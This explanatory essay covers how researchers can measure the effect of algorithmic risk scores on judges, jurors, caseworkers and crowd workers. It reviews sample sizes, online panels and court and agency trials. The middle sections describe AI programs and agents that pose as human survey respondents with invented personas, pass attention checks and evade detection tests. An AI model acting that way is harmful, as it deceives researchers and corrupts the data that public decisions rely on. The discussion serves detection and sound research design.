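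Researchers can also test whether effects differ between groups within their own sample, but they need enough people in each group. About 14% of Green and Chen's pretrial participants were black. At that share, roughly 55 of the 390 deciders in each experimental group would be black. Under the assumptions used earlier for sample size, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between black participants and the rest only if the score's effect on detention differed by about 14 points. Recruiting extra people from smaller groups would help. *Patient-Reported Experiences of Discrimination in the US Health Care System* did this with African American, Hispanic and low-income respondents, then used weights to restore the population's proportions.

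### When lay people make the real decision

A better sample of the public can't show how judges or caseworkers would respond. But in some proceedings, lay people make the decision. For example, Article 37.071 of the Texas Code of Criminal Procedure requires jurors in death-penalty cases to consider whether the defendant would probably commit further acts of violence. An experiment on how a risk score affects that judgement would need participants who resemble jurors.

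Even then, the relevant population is people who can serve on a jury, not all American adults. Jurors must be citizens and live in the area the court serves, and many states bar people with felony convictions. Lawyers can have some candidates removed, and in death-penalty cases judges also exclude people whose opposition to execution would prevent them from following the law. These rules select people partly by their views on punishment and their experience of the courts, both of which might change how someone responds to a score.

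To study jurors, researchers could recruit people who have come to a courthouse for jury duty, as Simon and Mahan did, or ask online participants the questions that a court would use to screen jurors. They would also need to let participants discuss the case in groups. A juror who gives a high score too much weight may persuade the others or be talked out of it, and an experiment on people working alone can't show which is more likely.

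## How can researchers know that a person made the decisions?

Dressel and Farid recruited their participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, as did Green and Chen. Amazon closed the platform permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its page *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). It had stopped accepting new customers two months earlier. Amazon cited only an "assessment" of its services, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), and named no replacement. Many researchers had already moved to Prolific and CloudResearch, which offer better quality controls, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

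Nobody can now repeat Green and Chen's 2021 experiment with its original population. A researcher could show the same cases to people on Prolific. But if the score no longer made participants stricter about loans, she couldn't tell whether the original result was a fluke or whether Prolific's members respond differently. Running the experiment on Prolific and the original platform at the same time would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

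Green and Chen also recruited in 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they had no reason to worry that participants were using chatbots to answer. Anyone who repeats their work today has reason to worry about this.

### A second algorithm in the control group

Chatbots are a problem for any study of human judgement, but especially for experiments on algorithmic advice. A participant who pastes a defendant's profile into a chatbot and copies its answer has taken an algorithm's advice, and the researcher has no record of it. If this happens in the control group, that group no longer shows how people decide unaided.

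Suppose that people who decide for themselves detain 40% of defendants without a score and 50% with one, so the true effect is 10 points. Now suppose that 20% of participants in both groups copy a chatbot that detains 60% of defendants, and ignore the displayed score:

- without the score: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44%
- with the score: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52%

The measured effect is 8 points instead of 10, because a fifth of the participants don't respond to the score. The chatbot's severity doesn't change the effect, because it raises both rates by the same amount. To detect the smaller effect equally reliably, the researcher would need about 56% more participants.

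Other patterns of use can distort the result in either direction:

| Who copies the chatbot | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| 20% of both groups; it detains 60% | 44% | 52% | 8 points |
| 20% of the control group only; it detains 60% | 44% | 50% | 6 points |
| 20% of the control group only; it detains 30% | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
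| 20% of both groups; it detains 60% without the score and 85% with it | 44% | 57% | 13 points |

Participants in the control group could easily use chatbots more, because they have no other help. The result in the last row could occur if participants paste the whole page, including the score, into a chatbot, and the chatbot's answers match the score more closely than people's decisions do.

Green and Chen's design would be especially vulnerable to chatbot use, because it uses one group's predictions to interpret another group's decisions. Only the people making predictions earned a bonus for accuracy, so they would have more reason to consult a chatbot. If they used one and the people making decisions didn't, the "perceived risk" in the regression would partly be the chatbot's estimate.

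### A program that passes for a person

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, described a program he had built to complete surveys while posing as a human. One part reads the questions and enters the answers, which the other part chooses using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Each time, the program takes on an invented person's age, education, income and politics, and it records its earlier answers so that later ones stay consistent.

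Westwood tried the program on 20 attention checks, which tested whether it followed instructions, understood a passage, reasoned correctly and promised to pay attention. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials (300 per check), a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon. He also gave it tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing code in an old programming language, and it declined 97.7% of them.

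In a test more relevant to experiments, Westwood had the program take part in a political science study of whether Americans are more willing to attack a country that isn't a democracy. The program supported a strike on a non-democracy in 57% of trials and on a democracy in 23%, a gap of 34 points. Among people in an earlier replication, the figures were 50% and 41%, a gap of 9 points. When asked, the program could usually state the researchers' hypothesis. In a second study, on welfare, it exaggerated the effect by only 3 points. A program like this can therefore exaggerate an effect as well as weaken it, though Westwood didn't test it on risk scores.

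The 99.8% figure measures how well the program answered the questions, not how many such programs are taking surveys. Westwood generated most of the answers directly from the language model, without entering them on a survey website, so the figure doesn't show whether the program would pass checks on typing or mouse movements. He didn't compare the program with a large human sample answering the same questions or try to enrol it on a panel. He says he does not claim that such programs dominate online panels.

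Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood showed only that this kind of fraud is possible. A program can complete a survey from a link much more easily than it can keep an account on a platform such as Prolific, where it would need a credible history and have to pass checks that compare its behaviour across many studies. They also distinguish both cases from that of a person who gets a chatbot's help with some answers, which calls for different evidence and remedies.

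The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's study, rejected the reply in May 2026, and its authors posted it unchanged. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their main point is still correct, and Westwood largely accepts it. Some of their other points are weaker. For example, according to his manuscript, Westwood released the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them, though they complain that he withheld his code.

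They also describe the methods for dealing with chatbot help as well established, citing *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), which two of them co-wrote. That study estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model to summarise a text. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that figure by only about half.

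### How common is it?

The most informative figures come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave a survey with 12 detection tests to people in person, to AI agents (programs that can operate a website on their own) and to participants on seven platforms. They chose the five tests that best distinguished the people from the agents, and flagged any respondent who failed at least one of the five.

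| Where participants came from | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

On Prolific the tests flagged 12 participants, and the difference between that rate and the in-person rate could be due to chance. Some of those flagged on any platform may be humans who looked up an answer and pasted it in. Undetected agents seem unlikely to be common on the better platforms, at least until agents become cheaper to run. The tests caught all six agents that outside experts had built without seeing the survey. An agent whose designer knew the tests escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1.

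If agents made up 6% of a sample, they would have a limited effect on the results even if they exaggerated effects. If they answered like Westwood's program in the military study and the rest of the sample answered like the people in the replication, the gap would grow from 9 points to 10.5. If agents made up 41% of the sample, the gap would grow to about 19 points.

Prolific's researchers report lower rates in a 2026 preprint that the company funded. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, they flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the detection tool. The participants also had high approval ratings, which may help explain why the Mechanical Turk figure is so far below Zhang and colleagues' 41%.

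None of these figures shows how many people consult a chatbot and then enter the answer themselves. Zulkey (2024) reported in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* that about a third of online survey takers said in 2024 that they had used such tools to answer questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. People copy text for other reasons too, but many of the answers looked machine-written, and one referred to how "humans" experience confusion. On the better platforms, a real person who gets help from a chatbot is probably a bigger concern than a program working alone.

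News reports on Mechanical Turk's closure repeated an older and higher estimate, that up to 46% of its workers used AI. That figure comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), which estimated that 33% to 46% of workers used AI on one task, summarising abstracts. The researchers said it was unclear whether the result would apply to tasks less suited to language models.

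A release decision takes one click, so participants have less reason to seek help than when they have to write. Fogliato and colleagues' participants spent a median of ten seconds on each assessment, and copying the profile into a chatbot could easily take longer. But an AI agent that completes the whole survey saves participants from copying anything, and a bonus for accuracy gives them a reason to look for a better answer than their own.

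The person answering may also not be who they claim to be. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues studied Mechanical Turk accounts with a record of poor answers. When they showed these respondents pictures of objects, 96% used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an aubergine. Video interviews confirmed that the respondents were people, and the researchers found worker accounts for sale on Facebook. The studies ran from 2018 to 2023, so Green and Chen's requirement that participants be in the United States may not have excluded everyone abroad. Their comprehension questions probably removed some of these people.

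### What the safeguards can establish

Verified panels check who holds each account. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* describes matching members to a mobile phone number and to public records such as the voter file. This makes it hard for one person to run many accounts, but the rightful owner can still get answers from a chatbot. Verasight is also describing its own methods, and *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that nobody has independently validated the platforms' defences against determined attacks. Panels that select people from a list are less exposed to AI respondents than those anyone can join, since *Public opinion trends in American society* argues that the threat is much greater when an AI can volunteer for a sample.

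Researchers can learn more from records of how people entered their answers. Typing patterns were Zhang and colleagues' most effective test, and by themselves flagged 37% of the Mechanical Turk sample. But an experiment in which people only click "release" or "detain" records no typing, so researchers would have to add a written question. Response times are a poor substitute. Chetverikov (2026) argued in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times do not imply bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suspected bots in their own data partly because of such response times. They conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that their evidence was insufficient, though they still think such studies are at risk.

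As with attention checks, researchers should exclude people only for what they did before assignment, in this case how they answered the written question, because seeing a score may make people answer faster or more uniformly. Researchers can still use later records to check whether the result changes when they leave out the doubtful cases.

Asking participants not to use AI is easy, but Rilla and colleagues warn that drawing attention to AI use can make people suspicious. In this kind of experiment, the request might also change how much participants trust the algorithm's score. A general request to work without outside help, worded identically for both groups, would carry less of that risk.

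A supervised session, in person or by video, gives the best assurance that a particular person made the decisions unaided. However, it needs staff, raises privacy concerns, may make participants more guarded about race or punishment, and limits the sample size. Under the assumptions used earlier for Green and Chen's experiment, 50 deciders in each group would be enough to reliably detect a shift in detention only if it were about 13 points or larger. A small supervised sample is therefore more useful for checking the detection tools than for measuring the effect. Zhang and colleagues used their supervised sample to find out which tests real people fail, and discarded several that more than 16% of them had failed.

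Researchers who want to study officials can recruit them through their employer, which already knows who its staff are. An open link is much riskier, even for a specialist survey. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* reports that AI-generated responses affected a recent online podiatry survey, and lists warning signs such as identically formatted email addresses and a refusal to give professional details. An agency could instead send each employee a personal link that works only once. Researchers would then know who received the survey, but not whether they answered it alone. Staff would also need a credible promise that their managers won't see their answers.

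## Do officials respond as crowd workers do?

An agency that runs an experiment on its own staff will get far fewer participants than it could recruit online, but the smaller sample is worth accepting if officials respond to a risk score differently from lay people. Few researchers have given both groups the same task, so most of the evidence comes from comparing separate experiments.

### What judges share with lay people

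Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments using short written cases (vignettes) in which judges and jurors showed many of the biases that psychologists find in other people. The wording of a choice influenced their decisions, an effect called framing. Once they knew how something had turned out, they overestimated how predictable it had been. They also gave too little weight to how common an outcome is.

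Judges also simplify their decisions. Dhami and Ayton found that a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the judges in their experiment, although judges say they consider many factors. A risk score could easily become one of the two.

Knowing that judges and crowd workers share biases doesn't tell us how strongly a score would influence judges, because one person may shift their estimate a tenth of the way towards a number they are shown and another more than half.

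### What the job might change

Officials may already know how common the bad outcome is. Green and Chen's lay participants greatly overestimated the risk of default until they saw the score, and the drop in their estimates hid the extra caution it caused. A loan officer who already expects the true rate of about 15% has little to correct, so any such caution would be easier to see in her decisions. If she followed the two equations for lay participants, seeing the score would raise her chance of rejecting a typical applicant with a 15% risk from about 4% to 8%.

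Officials also know things about local conditions that crowd workers don't. A judge may know that defendants from one part of the county miss court because the bus service is poor, or that the local jail is dangerously crowded. This gives her reasons to depart from an algorithm's score. The short defendant profile in an experiment leaves out most of what she would need to apply this knowledge, so the experiment may make judges look more like lay people than they are.

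Officials are accountable for their decisions, so they could follow a high score more closely than crowd workers for fear of blame. They could also follow it less closely if they see judging cases as their own professional skill and resent a formula that seems to replace it.

There is some evidence that experienced people discount advice. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Suppose an expert and a lay person both estimate a risk at 50%, and an algorithm correctly puts it at 30%. If the expert moves a fifth of the way towards the advice and the lay person moves halfway, the expert ends up at 46% and the lay person at 40%, which is closer to the true risk.

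Forecasting is a different job from deciding cases, and an official who discounts a score may have good reasons that a forecaster lacks. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that professionals will use a tool better than crowd workers did.

### How a risk assessment changed judges' sentences

The best-known vignette experiment with officials is reported in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020). Each of the 340 judges read one written case about a man convicted of a drug offence and could sentence him to probation, jail or prison. Green and Chen criticised the experiment for recording only the sentences the judges chose.

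The researchers randomly assigned each judge to one of four versions of the case. They varied only whether the defendant was relatively poor or well off, and whether the file included a risk assessment. Extracts in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* describe the poorer man as a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school, and the other as a computer technician with a degree. The risk assessment was the same for both. These were the judges' chances of sending each man to jail or prison:

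| | Poorer defendant | Better-off defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Risk assessment shown | 61.2% | 44.4% |
| Change | +15.4 points | −15.1 points |

Judges were more lenient towards the poorer man when they had no risk assessment, but towards the better-off man when they had one. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction. The changes for the two men almost exactly cancelled out, so the overall incarceration rate stayed at about 53%. A researcher who had looked only at that rate would have concluded that the assessment had no effect.

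Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty can make a man seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another. If the risk assessment led judges to give more weight to future crime (a change in risk weighting), poverty would become a reason for severity rather than leniency. They also suggest that stereotypes may have led judges to see a poor man as riskier than a wealthier man with the same score (a change in perceived risk). The judges' sentences alone can't show which of these changes happened.

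The result for the better-off man is hard to explain by risk weighting alone. Judges who saw the assessment became more lenient toward him, even though it rated his risk as moderate to high. Perceived risk may explain this. The judges may have expected a worse rating, or decided that a man with a degree and a skilled job was safer than his score suggested.

Each judge decided only one case, so repeated answers from the same person are not a problem, but the groups were small. If each version went to about 85 judges, the standard error of each change is about 7.6 points, which makes both changes barely statistically significant at the usual threshold. The evidence for the reversal is stronger, because the gap between the two men shifted by 30.5 points with a standard error of about 11. The true shift could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 51 points.

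Skeem and colleagues had tentatively expected the defendant's wealth to affect sentences in the same way with or without the risk assessment, so they had not predicted the reversal. They chose a case in which either probation or incarceration was a reasonable sentence, because a judge's biases can influence such decisions most. They warn that the effect would probably be weaker in a real courtroom, where judges see more material and meet the people involved, and that it might not appear for other crimes or for defendants with lower risk scores.

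Even so, experiments with lay people have found effects in the same direction. Starr's law students also judged the poorer man more harshly once they saw risk scores, although in her experiment he had the higher score. This is weak evidence that judges and law students respond alike, because the cases and scores differed.

### Citizens and civil servants in the Netherlands

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave nearly the same task to citizens and then to civil servants. Participants imagined sitting on the board of a Dutch secondary school that had to let one of three new teachers go. Parents and other local people can serve on such boards, so the citizens were playing a role they could actually hold.

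For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for expected future performance. The two always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The outcome was whether participants followed the score and dismissed the teacher with the lowest one:

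| | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2: 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by checking whether people followed an algorithm's advice more often than a human expert's when the same information contradicted it. They found no sign of this in any of the studies. The differences among citizens could easily be due to chance, while civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the human experts.

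Without the comparison with human experts, a researcher might blame the algorithm for a habit of deferring to any expert. But the comparison measures whether people favour algorithms over humans, not whether they follow either one too much. Someone told that a score is 95% accurate might reasonably trust it over a personnel officer's opinion. Around four fifths of citizens instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. If they believed the accuracy claim, they may have relied on the score too little.

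In the second and third studies, the researchers also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They gave the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one, and analysed only the answers of participants of Dutch descent. The table shows how often these participants dismissed her:

| | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname | Difference |
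|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% | +1.0 points |
| Citizens, human experts' score | 6.2% | 12.9% | +6.7 points |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% | −3.2 points |
| Civil servants, human experts' score | 10.7% | 7.1% | −3.6 points |

Across both sources of advice, citizens dismissed the teacher 12.3% of the time when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this as evidence of selective adherence, but whether the gap is significant at the 5% level depends on the test. The p-value is 0.042 if the test counts only a difference in the predicted direction and 0.083 if it counts a difference in either direction. Most of the gap also came from participants who thought that humans had produced the score. Among those who saw an algorithm's score, the gap was one percentage point. The difference between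 the two sources could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that algorithms reduce the bias. However, it provides only weak support for the claim that people follow *algorithms* selectively.

Civil servants showed the reverse pattern, dismissing the teacher less often when she had a Moroccan surname (5.0%) than when she did not (8.3%). The gap between surnames differed by 7 percentage points between the two studies, or about 2.7 standard errors. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the reason for it is unclear.

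Between the second and third studies, the Netherlands had a political scandal over childcare benefits. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that took nationality as an input to flag applications for extra checks. They had wrongly accused many families of fraud, often families of foreign descent. A parliamentary report in December 2020 led the government to resign the following month. The survey of civil servants began on 2 February 2021.

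Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. But all the citizens answered before the scandal peaked, and all the civil servants answered afterwards. The researchers would have needed some officials who answered before the peak, or some citizens who answered after it, to separate the effect of being an official from the effect of the scandal.

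They offer some evidence for their explanation. A third of the civil servants named the scandal when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Among the 498 who said they had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the algorithm's disadvantage was smaller and could be due to chance (6.9% followed it, against 8.8% for human experts). However, if the two kinds of score were split evenly among those 498, the disadvantage would be about 3 points larger among the better-informed civil servants, with a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain that difference too. People who follow news about algorithms may also have distrusted them before the scandal.

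The civil servants in the third study belonged to a panel linked to the government, so they may have been especially careful not to appear prejudiced. They also always saw the lowest score next to the best evaluation, whereas about half the citizens saw it next to a mixed one. Civil servants therefore had more reason, on average, to ignore the score. This difference in pairing could explain why they followed scores less often overall, but not why they treated the two sources or the two surnames differently.

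### Caseworkers with a chatbot

More recent advice tools often use a large language model. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how such advice affects nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Government eligibility workers decide the claims, but the caseworkers have to apply the same rules.

Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme. The questions were based partly on errors that official audits had found, and one asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot. The researchers had written correct and incorrect suggestions in advance, so they could set the accuracy of each person's chatbot, from 53% to 100%.

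| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49.0% |
| 53–73% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 76.3% |

Caseworkers answered more accurately when the chatbot's advice was more accurate, but the benefit levelled off. With a chatbot that was almost always right, they still got nearly a quarter of the questions wrong. On the hardest questions, the control group was right 22% of the time, compared with 65% for caseworkers with a perfect chatbot. If the perfect chatbot misled nobody, it corrected just over half of the answers to these questions that would otherwise have been wrong.

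Caseworkers also followed bad advice. On the questions that the control group found easiest, an incorrect suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds. This is close to automation bias as the Dutch researchers define it, because many of these caseworkers would have known the right answer without help. The Dutch participants could see the conflicting evidence on the screen, whereas the caseworkers had to remember the rule and trust their memory over a confident answer.

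Caseworkers ignored good advice and followed bad advice despite their professional experience, as lay people did in the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. But Gosciak and colleagues did not give lay people the same questions, so it is unknown whether caseworkers made these errors more or less often than crowd workers would have.

The questions also had correct answers, unlike a release decision, so the experiment didn't measure how participants weigh risk. 37% of participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main analysis because caseworkers are often distracted at work too, and the results were similar without them. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers' use of a real chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot. The experiment couldn't detect such a decline because it put a suggestion beside every question.

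### Giving both groups the same cases

Officials are hard to recruit in large numbers. *The influence of risk assessment evidence on judicial sentencing decisions* (2018), a master's thesis, reports a vignette experiment with 170 judges, half as many as in Skeem and colleagues' study. The table shows the smallest change in detention that experiments could reliably detect with samples of officials if half saw a score, assuming that officials differ in strictness as much as Green and Chen's crowd workers did.

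| Officials in total | One decision each | 30 decisions each |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 21 points | 10 points |
| 340 | 15 points | 7 points |
| 1,345 | 8 points | 4 points |

Asking each official for more decisions makes small effects considerably easier to detect, but judges who would answer one question may refuse to answer thirty. None of these samples could reliably detect a change as small as the 2.4 points that Green and Chen reported in their pretrial setting. A study of officials that finds no clear effect therefore doesn't show that officials are less susceptible than crowd workers.

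A better design would give officials and lay people the same cases during the same weeks, and randomly assign half of each group to see a score. Any news about algorithms would then reach both groups. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) used part of this design in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*. They gave crowd workers and a separately recruited group the same task, based on a tool from the Catalan justice department, to test whether professionals predict violent reoffending better than non-experts. Participants made predictions, so a study of release would also need to ask them for release decisions.

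The number of officials limits how small a difference such a comparison can detect. With 340 judges and 780 crowd workers making 30 decisions each, researchers could reliably detect a difference between the groups in the score's average effect only if it were at least about 9 points. Recruiting unlimited crowd workers would lower that threshold only to about 7 points, so extra money would be better spent on recruiting judges.

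The comparison would work better for how decisions respond to risk. Green and Chen's pretrial slope increased by 0.27, with a standard error of about 0.04. With 340 judges, the standard error would be about 0.06. If the score didn't change the judges' slope, the difference between judges and crowd workers would be nearly four times its standard error, so the experiment would probably detect it.

This would require additional judges to estimate risk, because crowd workers' estimates may not match judges' own. Alternatively, the same judges could both estimate risk and make the decisions. *What's risk got to do with it*, a vignette experiment on confining young offenders, was designed to test whether judges' and probation officers' estimates of reoffending explain how a risk label affects their decisions. Asking the same people both questions requires fewer participants, but it brings back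 the danger that estimating risk changes the decision.

Researchers could also test several versions of a score on a large sample of crowd workers, then show a small sample of officials only the two or three that made the most difference. But they might then drop a version that matters only to officials, such as one that records whether the user overrode the score. Crowd workers have little reason to care about that record, but an official might have to answer for it. Researchers should therefore choose at least one version based on how the agency works, whatever the crowd workers' results.

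Officials who volunteer may also differ from their colleagues. In the Dutch study, 41% of invited civil servants completed the survey. Their average age was 55, compared with 46 across the civil service, and 28.5% were women, compared with 42%. Busy or sceptical officials may be the least likely to take part, and they may also respond differently to a score. An agency can check for some of these differences by comparing its records of past decisions by staff who agreed to take part and staff who declined.

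## Do the results match what happens in courts and agencies?

The online experiments suggest three predictions about officials. Scores should make them give risk more weight, they should use the same advice differently for black and white people, and they should struggle to tell good advice from bad. Researchers have also studied real decisions, including one set made outside government:

| Place and decision | What the researchers compared | Random assignment? |
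|---|---|---|
| Dane County, Wisconsin: release before trial | Cases with and without a risk assessment | Yes |
| Virginia: sentencing | Sentences before and after the state adopted a tool | No |
| Kentucky: bail | Cases with and without a recommendation | No |
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania: child-welfare calls | Decisions before and after adoption, and with correct and incorrect scores | No |
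| Douglas County, Colorado: child-welfare reports | What teams said and decided in recorded meetings | Yes, of access to scores |
| A selective US university: admissions | Two different scores for the same applicants | Yes |

In none of these studies did officials state their own estimate of the risk, which makes the first prediction very hard to test.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, the last digit of the case number determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment at a defendant's first hearing. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe this experiment in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* and believe it was the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges in real criminal cases. Court staff gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. It listed three risk scores, a recommendation on bail, and the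 age and criminal history on which these were based. A clerk assigned the numbers in order and nobody else knew which would come next, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into.

The first year of the trial covered 1,891 people. The judge could ask for a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return to court, or a cash bond. The judge required cash in 25.2% of cases without the assessment and 25.6% with it.

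With samples of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 4.3. That range includes the 2.4-point fall in detention that Green and Chen reported online, so the trial doesn't contradict their result. To detect an effect of 2.4 points reliably, the court would have needed about 10,300 cases, which would have taken more than five years to collect at the same rate.

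The online pretrial experiment also gives reason to expect a small average effect. Participants who saw a score became more lenient towards low-risk defendants and harsher towards high-risk ones, and these changes largely cancelled out.

Studies without random assignment have found larger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues of 22 such studies, in which the odds of incarceration with a tool were 0.63 times the odds without one. That reduction would lower an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%, though they call it small. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Officials who adopt a tool often want to jail fewer people and may change other rules at the same time, so the trial's estimate deserves more trust, at least for Dane County.

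*Experimental Evaluation* also reports enough counts from the trial for a rough check of whether the assessment improved decisions. The share of all defendants who received a signature bond and then missed court was 23.1% without the assessment and 23.3% with it. The share who received a signature bond and returned to court was 51.6% without it and 51.1% with it.

The second pair of figures is enough to calculate the change in unnecessary cash bonds, even though nobody can observe who would have returned without paying. Suppose 70% of each group would have returned on a signature bond. Then 70 − 51.6 = 18.4% received an unnecessary cash bond without the assessment, and 70 − 51.1 = 18.9% with it. Random assignment makes the true share who would have returned about equal in both groups, so the difference is about half a point whatever that share is. For new crimes, both kinds of error fell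 by about one point each. Chance could explain all of these changes.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analysed the trial with a more formal method. It found no significant change in either kind of error, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, and the tool alone made more errors than the judge alone. In the online experiments, the algorithm usually predicted better than the participants, so they could improve by moving their predictions towards the algorithm's. In Dane County, following the recommendations more closely might have made decisions worse, so the lack of improvement doesn't show that the judge misused good advice.

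The judge followed the recommendations in 70% of the cases with an assessment. That figure alone is weak evidence that the recommendations influenced the judge, because a judge who never saw them would also agree with many of them.

Two features of the trial make it hard to compare with an online experiment. The printout contained a recommendation and the defendant's record as well as scores, whereas Green and Chen showed only a percentage. The same judge also decided cases with and without the printout. This keeps differences in strictness between judges from distorting the result, but the judge may have learned from the printouts which facts most affect the tool's output, then used that knowledge in cases without one. If so, the trial would understate the tool's effect. Imai and colleagues assume that cases did not affect each other in this way and report a check that supports the assumption.

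### Do scores make officials give risk more weight?

Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but found no detectable improvement in public safety or the incarceration rate. In their 2019 draft, they wrote that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones.

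This resembles the steeper response to risk in Green and Chen's pretrial experiment, but better predictions could also produce it. Suppose a judge gives six months in prison for every ten percentage points of perceived risk. Without scores, she thinks two offenders each have a 40% risk and sentences both to 24 months. The scores are 25% and 55%, and she believes them, so she gives sentences of 15 and 33 months. The sentences now differ by 18 months, although she weighs risk exactly as before. A judge who already knew which offender was riskier, but began to take risk into account only after seeing the scores, could give the same sentences.

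Researchers cannot distinguish between these two judges using court records. Economists call this the "omitted payoff" problem, since the judge has aims that researchers do not observe. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing decisions in which the law allows judges to consider only risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' study of such bail decisions, in which judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. If the judges obeyed the law, they must have misjudged the risks. But choosing such cases removes the competing aims, and the online experiment was meant to study how much weight people give those aims.

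Imai and colleagues come closer by estimating the tool's effect separately for different kinds of defendant. They estimate that 67% were "safe", meaning they would return to court even on a signature bond, and 20% were "risky", meaning they would miss court whatever the bond. A cash bond would change the behaviour of the remaining 13%. If the scores made the judge more sensitive to risk, the judge should have treated higher-risk defendants more harshly and safe ones more leniently.

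The trial showed no clear pattern of this kind overall. For new violent crimes, there was some sign that the assessment made the judge harsher towards riskier men, with little effect on safe ones, but the effect was small and based on only 109 people who had committed such a crime. To estimate who belonged to which category, the researchers also had to assume that the judge had no other information that predicted behaviour, although the results changed little when they relaxed this assumption. Even if the pattern is real, it may not be evidence of risk weighting, which depends on what the judge believed defendants would do. The categories describe what defendants would actually do, so a judge who had only learned to spot dangerous men would produce the same pattern.

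Kentucky provides better evidence that a tool can change decisions through something other than its predictions. Judges there already saw risk scores before June 2011, when the state began adding a recommendation to cases below a certain score, according to *Algorithmic Help* (2023) in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous. Cases above the cut-off still had no recommendation, which gives researchers a comparison group. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. If judges would otherwise have set lenient bail in 50 of 100 such cases, they would set it in 65 to 70 with the recommendation.

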